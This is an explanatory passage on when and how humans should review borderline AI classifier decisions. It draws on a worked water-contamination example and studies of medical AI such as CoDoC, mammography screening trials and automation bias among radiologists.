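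CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, also accounts for how accurate the clinicians are. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). They trained it on cases that included the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are each right at every score, and refers a case to the clinician when its score lies in a range where the clinician does better.

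On British mammograms from 25,856 women, CoDoC found as many cancers as standard double reading, with 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians. In tuberculosis screening, it improved three of five commercial AI products. The other two were already much better than the radiologists, and CoDoC could barely improve them even when Dvijotham and colleagues chose the referral ranges using the test data itself.

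They also found that when there are few labelled cases, many different limits do equally well on those cases but differ in how well they do on new ones. CoDoC smooths its estimates to avoid this, and the smoothing helped when it had fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from. An engineer with 200 labelled samples should expect the same problem. CoDoC's results came from past records, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical setting hypothetical.

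In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, an AI classed low-risk mammograms as normal without any human reading, and radiologists read the rest twice with AI support. Each mammogram also went through standard double reading for comparison. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the strategy found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women. A summary of the results by Elías-Cabot and colleagues states that the trial did not show the strategy to be non-inferior, meaning no worse than double reading by more than a set margin. The extra recalls are a likely reason.

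The Swedish MASAI trial used AI more cautiously, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. It randomly assigned over 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening, according to Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. In the full results, published in January 2026, AI-supported screening found more cancers without more false positives. RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, reports that women in the AI group were 12% less likely to get a breast cancer diagnosis in the years after screening. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas, so referral alone may not explain the benefit.

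Results from one place may not hold in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, gives an average AUROC of about 0.89 for AI working alone, but estimates that the AUROC in a new screening programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

### The inspection, step by step

The steps below put the cheap checks first and hide the score until the reviewer has made a judgement.

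1. Check the inputs for wrong units, swapped sensors and readings unlike the training data. Every later comparison uses these numbers. If the sample is unfamiliar, its neighbours and the retrained networks can say little about it, so it should go straight to step 6.
2. Have the reviewer write down a judgement before seeing the score, based on the readings and anything else known about the sample, such as where it came from. This gives the company an opinion that the network has not influenced.
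3. Show the nearest training samples from both classes, with their labels and distances. In the experiments on example cases, people rejected wrong answers most reliably when the cases on display could contradict the model.
4. Check the laboratory records of those neighbours, because a clerical error can make a clear case look doubtful.
5. Reveal the score and the answers of networks retrained on resampled data. A split vote shows that the answer depends on which samples happened to be in the training set.
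6. Take a new measurement, or ask a second reader who hasn't seen the first one's answer. Steps 3 to 5 only reuse old data, whereas a new measurement adds information about the sample itself.
7. Record the decision, the reason and, when it becomes known, the true outcome.

If a nearly perfect laboratory test costs only 0.5, the company could skip to step 6. The other steps matter more when the test is slow or expensive, or when no such test exists. They also help the engineer find out why the network's score was borderline.

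For step 7, the radiologist Pesapane recommends writing a one-line note whenever the reader and the AI disagree (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). After a year, the notes show where the AI fails in that department. Dratsch, who studies how radiologists use AI, told RSNA that feeling accountable for one's decisions can also reduce overreliance.

The evidence for step 2 is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites studies in which judging first reduced overreliance on wrong advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, while the other eight gave their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output. The AI flagged an abnormality if its confidence was at least 0.6. Radiologists who saw the output immediately were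 24 percentage points more likely to report an abnormality just above that threshold than just below it. Among those who judged first, the difference was 11 points.

Judging first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. Those who did so were right 90% of the time, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, so they mostly ignored good advice as well as bad.

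A trial with a language model also found no clear benefit from judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, but the difference could be due to chance. Those who consulted the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so following it carried less risk.

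Hiding the score from the reviewer loses little information on borderline samples, because the network is right about half the time on them. The reviewer may at first lose useful information on samples in the queue that the network classified with high confidence, but any disagreement between the reviewer and the network then becomes a reason to order a laboratory test.

The record for sample B might look like this, with some details added to the example:

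| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Readings of (0.4, 0.2), no sign of a fault, similar to the training data |
| Technician's judgement | Probably clean, no known source of pollution nearby |
| Nearest training samples | Clean at a distance of 0.15, contaminated at 0.20 |
| Their labels | Laboratory records confirm both |
| Networks | Score of 0.550, and 116 of 200 retrained networks flag B |
| New measurements | Average of four: (0.33, 0.14), score of 0.485 |
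| Laboratory test | Contaminated |

The new measurements change the network's answer to "clean", but the score of 0.485 is far above the 0.05 limit for passing, so the technician orders a laboratory test. The test shows that the technician's judgement was wrong and the original flag was right. The record should include both the judgement and the flag, because the company needs to know how often its technicians and its network are wrong.

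### What if the reviewer is wrong too?

The limits of 0.05 and 0.5 assume perfect inspections. If a reviewer is wrong at a rate e on both clean and contaminated samples, and the company follows the reviewer's answer, an inspection costs

0.5 + 10pe + (1 − p)e.

This makes the band narrower:

| Reviewer's error rate | Pass below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.058 | 0.31 |
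| 10% | 0.066 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.085 | 0.107 |

Inspection is hardly ever worthwhile if the reviewer is wrong one time in five. This error rate should be measured on samples in the queue, which are often harder than average. The company can do this by adding samples with known laboratory results to the queue. If the reviewers do no better than the network on such samples, the company should spend the money on laboratory tests instead. The two tuberculosis products that CoDoC couldn't improve are an example of this problem.

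### What if the reviewer just agrees with the network?

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports an experiment in which radiologists reading mammograms often followed wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were more strongly influenced than experienced ones by suggestions that overstated the suspicion of cancer.

An AI can also mislead readers by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme to read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with an AI that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at fewer points per second on these images when using the AI.

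Some of that fall may have happened because readers recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round. Among healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the share that readers correctly judged normal rose from 21% to 39%. The study was also small, and deliberately included far more AI errors than readers would normally see. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' advice to set the AI's thresholds so that it misses as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false alarms.

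For the water company, this is another reason to hide the score at first and to check some samples that the network passed as clean. A technician who sees "clean, 0.98" may look less carefully.

### What if there is little time?

Reviewers rely more on the AI when they are rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but the experts abandoned correct first estimates after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

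Checking fewer cases carefully can therefore be better than rushing through more. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI sent 1,345 mammograms to a senior reader for an extra check. About 90% of these checks took no longer than a routine reading, or about a minute. The extra checks led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. With a stricter threshold, the AI would have sent only 896 mammograms, and the checks would still have found ten of the 11 cancers, so the other 449 checks found only one. Whether those 449 were worthwhile depends on what else the reader could have done with the time.

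When the queue is too long, the company can rank samples by expected saving, which is the lower of the expected costs of passing and flagging a sample, minus the cost of inspecting it. It should set aside time for the random checks first. Otherwise, the company will drop them first in a busy week, and nobody will notice if the confident answers get worse.

### Retraining on inspected samples

Laboratory results from the queue make useful training data, but they are not a representative sample of the water. Suppose the company inspects all 20 samples in the middle band and a random 18 of the other 180, and finds nine errors in the middle band and one among the 18. The error rate is 26% (10 of 38) among the inspected samples but 8% among all 200.

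The company can correct this by weighting each sample by one over its chance of inspection. The middle-band samples get a weight of 1 and the random ones a weight of 10, so the estimate is (9 + 10)/200, or 9.5%. The company can also use these weights in the training loss, so that the network doesn't learn mostly from borderline samples. But each error among the random samples now moves the estimate by five percentage points, so a larger random sample would make the estimate more reliable.

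Weighting cannot solve the problem without random checks, because the company would never get laboratory results for the samples the network passed with confidence. The retrained network would probably repeat the same confident mistakes. Using the network's own accepted answers as labels would make this worse, because its mistakes would then count as correct.

### When the right result is "undecided"

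Some inspections can't determine a sample's class. Suppose no laboratory could test sample B. Its new measurements are close to the boundary, the retrained networks disagree, and the nearest samples come from both classes. "Undecided" is then the accurate result, and choosing a class would hide the doubt. Sample C is also undecided if nobody can test it, because no training sample is similar enough to support an answer.

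Even a perfect measurement can't settle a case if the label is vague, as with the old and new legal limits for contamination. In medicine, there may be no agreed answer. The radiologists who labelled the images for *Who Goes First?* often disagreed about whether an abnormality was present.

The family still needs advice about its well. If the probability of contamination is about 0.5, telling them to keep using the water has an expected loss of 5. Telling them to stop has an expected loss of 1, since a false alarm has a loss of 2 for this family. The company should therefore advise them to stop until someone can test the water, but record the sample as "undecided, treated as contaminated". It should also leave the sample out of the training set, because the advice is based on the losses and isn't evidence of what the water contains.
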